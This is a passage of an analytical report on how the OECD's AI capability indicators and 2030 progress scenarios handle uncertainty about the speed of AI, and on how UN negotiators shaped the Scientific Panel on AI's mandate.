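"Red lines" depend much less on how fast AI advances. They are bans on particular uses, such as those that severely violate human rights, and a government can ban a use without knowing when AI will become good at it. Members placed red lines among the most important policies in the survey, but they agreed less about moratoriums or bans on advanced AI, which would directly slow or stop development. This is roughly what one would expect from a group divided over timing, because the case for a pause depends heavily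 on how soon dangerous capabilities might arrive.

The survey's top policies also included controlled training and deployment of high-risk models. This policy is not listed separately among the final ten, although the entries on disclosure and risk management partly overlap with it. It would have brought governments closer to the development of frontier models than either entry does.

The risk that governments cannot keep up depends on how fast AI advances relative to lawmaking. Regulation could fall behind even if AI progressed steadily, as long as parliaments were slower. Acceleration would widen the gap, but a gap does not prove that AI is accelerating. None of the ten policies is simply to make governments faster, but the OECD recommends strategic foresight, the systematic study of possible futures, so that governments can act before some trends become hard or impossible to reverse.

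### Disagreement over AGI

Members argued about AGI again in June 2024, while the report was still in draft. Some wanted the group to study what would happen if AGI arrived "by 2027 or sooner", as some experts and company leaders had predicted, and to prepare governments for that possibility. Others doubted that AGI was a coherent idea or that anyone could build it. Several thought the subject already received too much attention. One argued that large technology companies often drove the discussion to raise money.

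Other proposals fell somewhere in between. One member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically while familiar problems, such as invented facts, remain. Another wanted to start with the risks that had the best evidence. That approach favours harms that already exist, and a danger that only more capable systems could cause will usually rank low until those systems arrive.

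The OECD's 2024 chapter describes AGI's timeline, definition and premise as intensely debated, and cites the view that worrying about AGI's goals is premature. It does not give the distribution of dates by which the expert group's members expect AGI, which would have been more useful. Governments should probably prepare differently if half the group expects AGI in 2030 and half never expects it than if everyone expects it in 2050.

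At the meeting on the day of publication, Yoshua Bengio, a member of the group, presented a draft from the separate series of safety reports that he chairs. According to the OECD's summary (2025), the draft found that experts disagreed about some risks mainly because they expected capabilities to advance at different speeds. If that was also true of the group's members, many of their disagreements about importance came from different expectations about timing, which the survey did not cover.

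The one account of which side was larger comes from Emerj, a research company run by group member Daniel Faggella. It reported that most participants that day hesitated to make loss of control a near-term focus. This is one attendee's impression of a meeting that was open to government delegates and other outside experts, so it is weak evidence about the group itself.

### What a ranking can show about speed

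The survey ranked concerns but gave no dates for them. Two members might both regard loss of control as a potential catastrophe but expect the danger at different times, one in 2030 and the other in 2060. The second might still give it a 9 because preparation will take decades, or a 3 because other problems are more urgent, so readers can't infer the expected date from the score. The ranking might have been the same even if every member had expected everything to happen five years sooner.

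The period of 10 to 20 years applied only to actionability, so members could rate importance with any time horizon in mind. The Risk Global Pulse Check covered the next 18 months. A low position in one survey and a middling average in the other therefore do not show that experts rejected the same claim twice.

Listing ten benefits and ten risks was also a choice of format, which readers could easily mistake for a finding that the two balance. The staff kept nearly half of the benefits but only about a quarter of the risks, and members had scored risks somewhat higher in the early results, so a single list of the twenty most important items would probably have contained more risks than benefits. That still would not have shown that AI is likely to do more harm than good, because the number of items depends on how finely the staff divided each subject.

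A ranking is still useful for deciding what to work on first. Members could agree that alignment methods were inadequate and liability rules were unclear even when they could not agree on a date, and governments can act on both problems without a forecast. The ranking is less useful for deciding how quickly to act, or whether a slow remedy such as an international standard would be ready in time.

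In September 2023, some members pointed out that the survey had covered impact more than speed, and that people can respond better to gradual change. The OECD replied that it would try forecasting. With the company Hypermind, it designed an exercise to estimate the probability of some of the benefits and risks the group had identified, and to compare the experts' answers with those of "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. Invitations were due to go out in July 2024. The group turned to scenarios for future capabilities. According to the OECD (2025), in March 2025 members questioned a proposal to set these scenarios in 2035, because AI might advance so rapidly that governments also needed to know what could happen by 2030.

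## How the OECD turned uncertainty about speed into four scenarios for 2030

The OECD set its scenarios in 2030. To describe what AI might be able to do by then, the scenario team used the OECD AI Capability Indicators, a set of scales comparing AI with human abilities that another OECD team had released in June 2025. Scores on existing tests would not have helped much, because benchmarks stop being informative within a few years.

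### Nine abilities, five levels

The indicators grew out of the OECD's work on education and skills. For 25 years the organisation has tested 15-year-olds in its PISA studies, and the team behind the indicators hopes to lay the groundwork for "a PISA for AI", according to the OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025). The nine scales cover:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition and critical thinking, which includes knowing how far to trust one's own reasoning
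- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- physical manipulation
- robotic intelligence, the ability to act independently in natural surroundings

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers things that AI mastered long ago, and at level 5 AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for AGI. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped build the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Ideally the group would have used tests that both people and AI systems can take, but few exist, so it combined the evidence it could find with its own judgement.

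The OECD had much more evidence for its rating of AI vision than for its rating of social interaction. For vision, its specialists rated a sample of 120 applications. Half performed at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5, and the specialists settled on level 3 as the highest level at which AI was reliable. For physical manipulation, they found eleven useful benchmark tasks, but nothing that properly covered the top two levels. Few tests capture the full complexity of social interaction, so the specialists mostly analysed individual products, such as ChatGPT and Sony's social robot AIBO.

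The rule for awarding a level is also unclear. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025) says a system must reliably have most of the abilities described at a level, but the chapter on method says AI must reproduce all of them. The choice affects some ratings, such as the 3 the experts gave language models for language. That rating is easier to justify under the looser rule, because the models invented facts and could not learn as they went along.

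### The problem-solving scale

The OECD describes the five levels of problem solving roughly as follows:

| Level | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Solve a fully specified problem expressed in equations, constraints or structured data, such as drawing up a timetable |
| 2 | Solve a problem expressed in the standard terms of a field such as engineering, and work out how a situation might change over time |
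| 3 | Turn a description in everyday language into a structured problem and solve it, including social and ethical problems that someone describes directly |
| 4 | Observe a complicated social situation, identify what needs solving and devise an approach |
| 5 | Find and solve messy real-world problems that cut across several fields and affect one another |

The levels differ mainly in how much of the work someone has done before the AI starts. They range from level 1, where a person has already turned the problem into mathematics, to level 4, where nobody has pointed out that there is a problem.

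The experts rated AI at level 2 for problem solving, based on symbolic systems, older software that follows explicit logical rules and can beat any human at narrow jobs such as planning deliveries. Language models could accept a problem in everyday words, as level 3 requires, but they were so brittle that the OECD team put them at level 1 overall. The experts considered an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and thought it was too unreliable. They left later reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1, for the next edition, so the rating doesn't cover most of the models that Epoch AI links to the speed-up it found in 2024.

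### What the first ratings can show

The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024. AI reached level 3 in four domains (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and level 2 in the other five. The OECD acknowledges that a cluster of 2s and 3s was almost inevitable, because the experts put developments that AI had already achieved at the lower levels and those still to come at the upper ones. The ratings therefore don't show that AI is about halfway to human ability.

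The levels are not evenly spaced, either. Models stop inventing facts only at level 5 of the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, but they can already evaluate their own knowledge critically, which should help to prevent this, at level 3 of the metacognition scale. Some of the examples are also puzzling, and many people would swap the ones for levels 1 and 5 of metacognition. At level 1, a robot must work out whether it can adapt a vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests and how long that will take. At level 5, an assistant must find a file whose name refers to an eclipse and email it to someone called Jason.

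Because of these problems, the indicators cannot show how fast AI is advancing or whether progress is accelerating. A rise from 2 to 3 means that AI has improved, but it is not the same amount of progress as a rise from 3 to 4, or as a rise from 2 to 3 in another domain.

### The record up to October 2025

Hobbs and colleagues built their scenarios by reviewing research, interviewing experts and extending past trends, using information available up to October 2025. Their working paper does not represent the OECD's official view.

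They describe fast recent gains on tests. In 2023 AI did only slightly better than chance on a set of PhD-level science questions, and two years later it outperformed human experts. In 2025 it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On a test of tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders rated the output of leading systems as equal to or better than a person's 47.6% of the time. But those tasks were self-contained and precisely specified, and involved no communication with other people.

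Hobbs and colleagues also write that progress on benchmarks appears to have accelerated over the past decade, on the grounds that models master new tests sooner. This is fairly weak evidence, because designers often choose questions that the best models of the day get wrong. For one of the tests in the paper, an algorithm picked the wrong answers that would most mislead those models. If a test is just beyond what current models can do, models may master it soon even when progress is steady.

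As of October 2025, the authors thought AI still lagged behind people in several important ways. It did not keep learning after release, and on long tasks it often strayed from the goal without detecting the error. It also struggled with unfamiliar problems, physical work, and live social situations. One of the main uncertainties behind the scenarios is whether developers could fix these weaknesses with existing methods.

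### What could speed progress up or slow it down

For most of the past fifteen years, developers have improved AI mainly by making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Hobbs and colleagues give these trends and possible limits:

| Input | Trend | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | More than quadrupled each year since 2010 | Electricity and the supply of chips, around 2030 or later |
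| Training data | Grew 2.6 times a year since 2010 | New material on the web grows more slowly than demand |
| Cost of that computing power | Grew 2.8 times a year from 2015 to 2024 | Investors may stop paying if returns disappoint |
| Electric power for training | Grew 2.3 times a year from 2011 to 2025 | Local grids, and competition from other users |
| Algorithms | The computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 | Researchers may already have found the easiest improvements |

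If these trends continued, developers could by 2030 train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Quadrupling every year produces a 10,000-fold increase in a little over six and a half years, which is consistent with 2030 because GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Such a training run might need about 6 gigawatts of power, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts that all US data centres together used at the time of the estimate. Developers would probably have to spread the work over several sites to avoid overloading any one local grid.

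Data and water seemed less likely to stop progress before 2030. Developers can train models on video and audio as well as text, and models can generate their own practice problems in subjects where a computer can check the answers. Google halted a data centre project in Chile over concerns about water, but newer designs recirculate their cooling water. Money is harder to judge. The OECD cites a projection that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. Those companies evidently expect a return, but they may not get one.

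Recent progress came partly from developers increasing the computing power used to train models to reason by about ten times a year. The OECD paper cites an estimate that this computing power would reach the total available for training in 2026, after which it could grow only about fourfold a year. That would still be fast, but AI progress would lose one source of extra speed.

Further increases in computing power might also bring smaller gains. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, cost fifteen times as much per word of output as an updated GPT-4o, but users did not prefer it. Some people took this as a sign that the gains from scaling were running out. However, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both did substantially better than earlier models on a range of tests, and many users may not notice improvements in advanced mathematics or science. The OECD leaves open whether the gains are shrinking.

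Better algorithms could make up for some of the shortfall. The authors cite an estimate that these accounted for 5% to 40% of the gains in predicting text between 2012 and 2023, with the rest coming from larger models, more data and more computing power. But some of the most important new methods seem to bring large benefits only in large models, so a shortage of chips or power could also slow the search for better algorithms. The authors also cite an analysis that found this effect unlikely to be dramatic.

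### AI that helps to build AI

Hobbs and colleagues had mixed evidence on the research feedback loop, one of the inputs they consider. AI wrote an estimated 29% of American programmers' Python code in December 2024, and AI systems had found better algorithms for running data centres and training models. But experiments on productivity gave conflicting results. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with AI assistants finished tasks 26% faster, and another trial found a gain of about 30%. In a fifth trial, experienced developers working in their own areas of expertise were about 20% slower with AI tools, though they believed the tools had sped them up.

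Even the positive results do not imply that AI research speeds up by the same amount. Suppose coding takes up half the time on a research project and developers do it 26% faster. The project then takes only about 10% less time, because the other half is unchanged. If researchers spend much of that other half waiting for computing power to run experiments, better coding assistants will not help much. The paper mentions this bottleneck and another one, that ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the obvious ones.

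The OECD does not calculate whether gains from AI would outweigh these obstacles. Its fastest scenario combines AI's growing contribution to its own development with larger training runs and new human breakthroughs, so progress could accelerate without a strong feedback loop. Omitting the calculation is reasonable given the evidence, but it leaves governments without an estimate of the feedback loop, the mechanism that would matter most if progress sped up sharply.

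### Nine interviews and a review

The OECD interviewed nine technical experts from institutions in the Americas, Asia and Europe. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both members of the OECD expert group, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, and Jonas Sandbrink of Britain's AI Security Institute. None came from an African institution or from a company that builds frontier models. The whole expert group, which does include company staff, then reviewed the scenarios. Delegates from nine countries and members of the International AI Safety Report's writing team also gave advice.

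The experts expected AI in 2030 to perform at levels that matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. They expected the fastest gains in mathematics, programming and digital assistants, and slower ones in robotics, creativity and long-term planning. They had little confidence in these forecasts. Hobbs and colleagues report that all the experts considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, but don't say that they all accepted all four scenarios. Some thought AI could match or surpass people by 2030, while others doubted that it would do so even over decades.

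### The four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues call their scenarios Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The table shows what the most advanced AI can do in 2030 in each scenario. The numbers are levels on the OECD indicators, and those for Progress Stalls match the November 2024 ratings.

| | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
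|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on a computer | Tasks that take people hours, with frequent errors | Clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | Many professional tasks that take people about a month | Almost all professional tasks, of any length |
| What people still do | Write detailed instructions and check results | Define tasks and review important decisions | Set the overall direction and limits | Work with AI that pursues and revises broad goals |
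| Robots | Simple tasks in controlled settings | Harder tasks, still mostly in controlled settings | Some complex tasks in changing surroundings | Complex tasks in many industries, usually less well than people |
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
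| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each scenario has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, but then their speeds levelled off because flying near the speed of sound was impractical. Discoveries of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s as researchers exhausted their existing methods. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades. The cost of sequencing DNA fell at an increasing rate as new techniques arrived. These examples illustrate the four scenarios, but they can't be used to predict which one AI will follow.

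Progress could stall because of technical limits, but also because investors withdraw or governments restrict development. It could speed up because adoption brings in more money. AI companies could even reach a technical limit while investment is still booming.

The four scenarios assume that some abilities will keep improving faster than others. Eight variations relax this assumption. In one variation where progress stalls, AI gets better at mathematics and coding while almost all its other abilities stay the same. In Forgetful AI, a variation on Progress Continues, poor memory limits social skills and problem solving. The two variations on Progress Accelerates are AGI, which reaches level 5 on every scale, and superintelligence, which exceeds level 5 in everything except physical skills.

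The authors label the changes in level as changes "from 2025", but the starting ratings date from November 2024 and exclude later reasoning models. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 closely resembles the best systems of 2025 and still scores 2 for problem solving, the level the OECD had given to older symbolic software. The paper also describes AI reaching gold-medal standard in mathematics in 2025. If that would have raised the rating, Progress Stalls is scored too low and the paper overstates its distance from the other three scenarios.

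### Problem solving in four futures

Suppose a hospital's emergency department keeps running short of nurses at weekends. In the Progress Stalls scenario, where AI problem solving is at level 2, an analyst has to frame the shortage as a scheduling problem, specifying the shifts, staff numbers and legal limits on working hours. AI can then produce a good rota and predict how the shortage might develop, but nothing in that framing would lead it to look for causes beyond the rota.

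At level 3, in the Progress Slows scenario, the head nurse can explain the situation in ordinary words and leave AI to frame the problem. If she mentions that some staff find the weekend rota unfair, AI can take that into account, but she still has to notice and describe what matters.

In the Progress Continues scenario, at level 4, AI with access to the rota and staff messages may detect by itself that absences rose after a dispute about swapping shifts, and can then suggest ways to settle it. In Progress Accelerates, AI can handle the dispute, the budget, employment law and patient safety together, and talk to the people involved in a way that keeps their trust.

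Going from level 2 to level 3 saves the hospital some of the analyst's time. Going from level 4 to level 5 is also one step on the scale, but managers may then no longer decide what counts as a problem, which would be a bigger change in how the hospital runs.

In 2030, it could also be hard to tell which scenario had occurred, because problem solving is at level 3 in Progress Slows, in the stalled world where AI improves only at mathematics and coding, and in the Forgetful AI version of Progress Continues. Governments would need to look at several abilities together.

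### How the authors projected the length of tasks

The indicators provide no rate of progress, so Hobbs and colleagues added projections of METR's time horizon. For software, they start with GPT-5, which completed tasks of 137 minutes half the time. (The text also gives this as 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) After $n$ doublings the task length is:

$$L(n) = 137 \times 2^n \text{ minutes}$$

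The scenarios differ in how many doublings are completed by the middle of 2030, a period of 56 months if the count starts at the end of October 2025. In Progress Continues, each doubling takes seven months, so there are eight, and the result is about 585 hours. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. The first four take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, or about 43 months in total, and the fifth is still unfinished in mid-2030.

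| Scenario | Assumption | Approximate hours of human work by mid-2030 | Length given in the paper | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4.6 | 4 hours | 0.1 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 57 | 2 days | 1.4 |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every 7 months | 585 | 24 days | 15 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | More than 730 | More than a month | More than 18 |

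The last two columns differ so much because the OECD counts days of 24 hours and defines a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. METR's measure counts human working time, so a project of "24 days" would take one person about fifteen ordinary working weeks. The projection for Progress Continues is therefore much more ambitious than most readers will realise.

The projected task lengths assume that AI succeeds only half the time. The OECD notes that the length for 80% success would be a fifth to a tenth as long, which means roughly 60 to 120 hours of work in the Progress Continues scenario. Yet it describes AI in that scenario as completing month-long tasks "with high reliability", which its own figures for software don't support.

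The projected date for Progress Accelerates depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure the authors call "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, in 2034 if it took 3% less, and in 2037 with no acceleration. So far nobody can measure the acceleration well.

This kind of growth also cannot go on for long. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 90% as long, the total time for any number of doublings stays below a fixed limit:

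$$7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + \dots = \frac{7}{1 - 0.9} = 70 \text{ months}$$

Taken literally, the curve would reach an infinite task length in 2031. The authors avoid this by stopping at one month, where they expect the measure to stop being useful, and they present the projections as illustrations. The Progress Accelerates curve is best read as a picture of rapid improvement, not a forecast.

### Plausible, but how likely?

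Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but give none of them a probability because, they say, the uncertainty is too great for accurate forecasts. They ask policymakers to consider the full range, from AI that has barely improved since 2025 to AI that broadly surpasses people.

There are good reasons to leave probabilities out. A figure such as 15% for Progress Accelerates would look like a measurement, and officials might repeat it for years without mentioning the doubts behind it. The nine experts disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own expectations, and an average of their guesses would have hidden both facts. Government policy could also slow progress or speed it up, so a probability would have to include a guess about what the paper's own readers will do.

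Scenarios can also help governments find policies that make sense in every future. Better tests of AI systems and officials who understand the technology, for example, would be useful whether progress stalls or accelerates. A government that plans for a single forecast may neglect such measures, or commit itself to a policy that works only if the forecast is right.

But many decisions depend on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage, but only if progress accelerates. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of acceleration is above 5%. "Plausible" could mean 2% or 40%, so a finance ministry could read the whole paper and still not know whether to buy the safeguard. Without numbers, some readers will treat the four scenarios as equally likely, and others will pick the one that suits the policy they already wanted.

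The paper gives some hints about likelihood but leaves readers to combine them. The experts' expectations matched the two middle scenarios, which suggests that the outer two are less likely. In its arguments against Progress Stalls, the paper says that some useful new algorithms are likely by 2030, and that more scaling and reasoning training will probably bring at least small gains. If so, a complete halt is improbable, even though the paper treats it the same as the other three scenarios.

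Assigning probabilities to the four scenarios would also have been difficult because they do not cover every possibility. Progress could be rapid until 2027 and then stop, for example, so the probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The OECD could have avoided this problem by asking each expert separately about something measurable, such as the chance that AI can complete 100-hour software tasks half the time by the middle of 2030. The spread of answers would have shown how much the experts disagreed. But the interviews did not include any questions about probabilities. The OECD had no objection in principle to asking for them, since it had designed a forecasting exercise with Hypermind two years before.

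The OECD seems right to have published scenarios, but too cautious in publishing nothing else about their likelihood. Rough probability ranges from named experts would have carried little risk of false precision, and governments could have used them to judge whether Progress Accelerates was a remote possibility or likely enough to budget for.

### What the OECD has published since

The scenarios rely on indicators that the OECD planned, as of 2025, to update for the first time at the beginning of 2026. It also planned a monthly survey of experts and an attempt to anticipate breakthroughs. A notice on a European Commission website lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of the team's two priorities for 2026. But by early December the OECD did not appear to have published new ratings or revised scenarios.

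*The OECD AI exposure measure*, from May 2026, uses the OECD's existing indicators to compare AI's abilities with those that different occupations require. It is meant to help governments judge how AI may affect work over the next five to ten years. A small gap means that AI's abilities are already close to what the job demands. If the measure still uses the 2024 ratings, it will make many jobs look further from AI's reach than they are, especially jobs that depend on the kinds of reasoning AI has become better at since then.

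## How governments wrote the Scientific Panel's mandate

Governments promised the Scientific Panel in a short passage of the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, but did not settle how it would work. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations as co-facilitators, writing the drafts and looking for wording that every country could accept. They consulted governments in January and February 2025, then published an outline and five drafts. In August, the UN General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325.

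Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who had led research for the Advisory Body, called the process "arduous" in the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), citing the high stakes and member states' differing views. The negotiators dropped every instruction for the Panel to keep up with a fast-moving technology.

### The wording, draft by draft

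| Version | What the Panel should assess | Words about speed or the future | Reports | Updates to the General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, 22 September 2024 | Impacts, risks, opportunities | None | No schedule | None |
| Elements Paper, 28 February 2025 | Opportunities, **capabilities**, impacts, risks | "horizon scanning", "early warnings" | At least one assessment a year, plus specialised briefs | None |
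| Zero draft, 19 March | Opportunities, risks, **capabilities**, impacts | "timely and adaptive", "timely and responsive", "rapid advancements" | Outputs "including" one annual report | None |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Opportunities, risks, impacts | "timely and responsive" | Assessments including one annual summary report, plus thematic briefs | Two a year, to a new Plenary on AI |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Opportunities, risks, impacts | None | One annual non-prescriptive summary report, including thematic briefs | One a year |
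| Revision 3, 24 June | Opportunities, risks, impacts | None | As in revision 2 | Up to two a year |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Opportunities, risks, impacts | None | As in revision 2 | Up to two a year |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Opportunities, risks, impacts | None | As in revision 2 | Up to two a year |

Governments agreed in the Compact to create a panel that would provide "impact, risk and opportunity assessments", but this commitment did not mention capabilities. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the co-facilitators' outline, repeated that phrase but elsewhere added capabilities to the list, even in a passage summarising what the Compact required. It also proposed horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, so that the Panel could give "early warnings" about rapidly evolving technologies.

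Neither of those two ideas reached a draft resolution. The co-facilitators had presented the outline as a summary of the consultations, not necessarily as proposed wording, and they left both ideas out of the zero draft less than three weeks later. But they kept the reference to capabilities and asked for "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field".

The first revision dropped the word "capabilities", eleven weeks after it had first appeared. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil society project, the Panel would now assess opportunities, risks and impacts. Its work still had to be "timely and responsive", but the second revision removed that phrase, and it was never restored.

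A less obvious change in the second revision may have mattered more. Under the two earlier drafts, the Panel would produce outputs "including" one annual report, so it could have published more than one a year. In the second revision, the UN General Assembly negotiators used the words "amounts to" instead, which limited the Panel's assessments to one annual summary report plus thematic briefs.

### Why the words went

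Neither the drafts nor CADE's summaries explain why "capabilities" or "timely" was removed. The recorded disputes concerned other subjects. Maria Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026 that independence had "proved contentious" in the negotiations, according to the UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) records that governments also disagreed over a plan in the third revision for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance. They reduced it to a declaration in the fourth revision, and finally to consultations on "common understandings".

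The simplest explanation, though it is an inference, is that the negotiators reused wording from the Compact, whose three subjects are opportunities, risks and impacts. UN diplomats often settle arguments by returning to language that governments have already accepted. This would explain why the negotiators dropped both "capabilities" and "timely", since neither word was in the Compact's promise. It can't be the whole explanation, because governments also added things that the Compact did not contain, such as the thematic briefs.

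The second revision suggests that some governments also wanted a more limited Panel. Negotiators removed the words "timely and responsive", limited the Panel to one report a year, required that report to be non-prescriptive, halved the number of updates and told the UN to support the Panel within existing resources. Because all five changes go in the same direction, they were probably deliberate. However, CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that this draft also had less detail on the Dialogue, so some of the cuts may have been made only to shorten the text.

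Some governments may also have disliked the idea of a UN body comparing American, Chinese and other models, though the evidence is thin. In February 2026 the United States described such technologies as decisive for "economic and strategic competition", but it was objecting to the Panel as a whole, nine months after the word "capabilities" was dropped.

Companies do not seem to have asked for the change. The International Chamber of Commerce commented on the zero draft paragraph by paragraph without objecting to capabilities (ICC 2025). CCIA, an association of computer, communications and internet companies, did not argue against assessing them in its comments either (CCIA 2025). Both associations wanted the Panel to rely on existing research, and governments wrote that into the first revision. But the Compact already included a provision for the Panel to draw on existing initiatives and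 research networks, so it is unclear whether the lobbying made any difference.

### What the Panel may do

Under the final terms, the Panel publishes one summary report a year and presents it at the Global Dialogue. At the Panel's first update to the General Assembly, on 19 June 2026, the European Union said that AI capabilities "are evolving faster than annual reporting cycles". A report's measurements will also be somewhat out of date when it is published. If they are six months old by then, they will be eighteen months old just before the next report. If the length of tasks the best models can finish doubles every six months, it will have grown to eight times what the report measured.

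The report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe the pace of progress but cannot tell governments how to respond. Several delegations still asked for recommendations in June. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable" recommendations. Yoshua Bengio replied that the Panel makes none because it would quickly become politicised if it did.

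This restriction only slightly limits what the Panel can say about speed. Because a forecast is not a policy, the Panel can write that a trend, if it continued, would lead to a certain level of capability by a certain year. It probably can't name the level at which governments should step in, a question the Advisory Body had also left open.

Thematic briefs are the Panel's best tool for keeping up with AI progress. It may issue them "as it deems necessary", and the resolution does not limit their number or require governments to approve them. The European Union suggested nine topics, starting with recent developments in AI. Ressa's list of briefs under discussion covered the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, with possible briefs on uses of AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. None of the briefs on her list would track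 how fast the best models are improving.

The updates to the General Assembly are less useful for this purpose. There can be at most two a year, and their stated purpose is "to hear views". In June 2026 the co-chairs spoke for about nineteen minutes before a long series of statements from delegations. The co-chairs talked more about how the Panel worked than what it had found, since the report was due twelve days later. They could use a future update to alert governments to a sudden jump in capabilities, but because an update is a meeting, governments would still need something in writing to check.

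The Panel's assessments must synthesise and analyse existing research. The word "analyse" would let members fit their own trend line to METR's published data, for example, but they have no mandate to test models themselves. Even the co-facilitators' Elements Paper proposed new research only on gaps in countries' capacity. The Panel therefore has to wait for others to test a model and publish the results. Bengio warned the Assembly that studies of AI's impact take months or years to appear, while companies release the technology without waiting for them.

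Some of the most relevant information is never published. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that companies own much of the latest data on frontier capabilities and guard it closely. The resolution gives the Panel no power to demand this data. Members may informally consult outside experts, who could include company researchers, but readers cannot check what members heard in private conversations.

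Governments made the exclusion of military AI stricter as the talks went on. In the third revision, the UN General Assembly negotiators wrote that the resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain. In the fourth, they extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel can still assess frontier models, which companies develop mostly for civilian customers. It can presumably also report that a model has become good at finding flaws in software, though not how an army might exploit that skill. It cannot assess systems that armed forces build for themselves, however advanced, or examine the use of AI in war, which was one of the main worries in the Advisory Body's poll.

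The UN Secretariat has to support the Panel "within existing resources and mandates", with no new budget. States, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Bengio described the members' meeting in Madrid in April 2026 as crucial to finishing the report on time, and asked governments to keep funding such meetings. Most members were already attending two or three meetings a week. The Panel can manage an annual report this way, but frequent briefs on new models would need more staff or much more of the members' time.

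The General Assembly can reconsider these terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Panel's first members serve until February 2029, so governments could change the mandate, and even restore the missing words, while those members are still in office.

### Development in the Global Dialogue's purpose

Successive drafts included more wording about development and less about speed. In the zero draft, contributing to the Sustainable Development Goals was one of several functions of the Global Dialogue. From the second revision onwards, it was part of the Dialogue's purpose. In the adopted text, countries are to discuss AI governance "with a view to" helping AI contribute to the goals and closing digital divides between and within countries.

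The resolution then lists seven topics for discussion. One was just "capacity gaps" in the second revision, but by the third it ran to about forty words and covered access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries. The negotiators also added open-source software, open data and open models, which can make AI cheaper to adopt. None of the seven topics is the pace of AI progress, though the concern about acceleration fits naturally under the development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems.

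The Group of 77 had pushed hard for this emphasis. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq, speaking for the group, said its "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had compromised on capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The European Union said its priorities were the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to more than governments. The final text addressed both sides' priorities.

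The Panel's mandate also covers development. The resolution "stresses" that the work of both bodies will help to improve capacity-building. Governments that want the Panel to spend more of its limited time on access to computing power, and less on forecasting frontier models, can quote that sentence, and the resolution has no equivalent sentence in support of more forecasting.

### Other designs for the Panel

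Pouget and colleagues had argued a year earlier that no single body could do everything governments wanted. They wrote their analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, and Oxford University after a workshop in July 2024. They proposed two reports because they reasoned that one covering every country's concerns and involving governments closely would be slow, while many governments would feel that a quick, technical one wasn't theirs.

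The proposal called for two reports. The UN would produce a broad report over several years, with governments helping to write it. This report would follow the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where representatives of 195 states approve the summary line by line and a full cycle takes five to seven years. Independent scientists would write the other report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. An organisation outside the UN, perhaps the OECD, would host it. The proposal put forecasts and scenarios in this second report because governments that helped draft them might politicise them.

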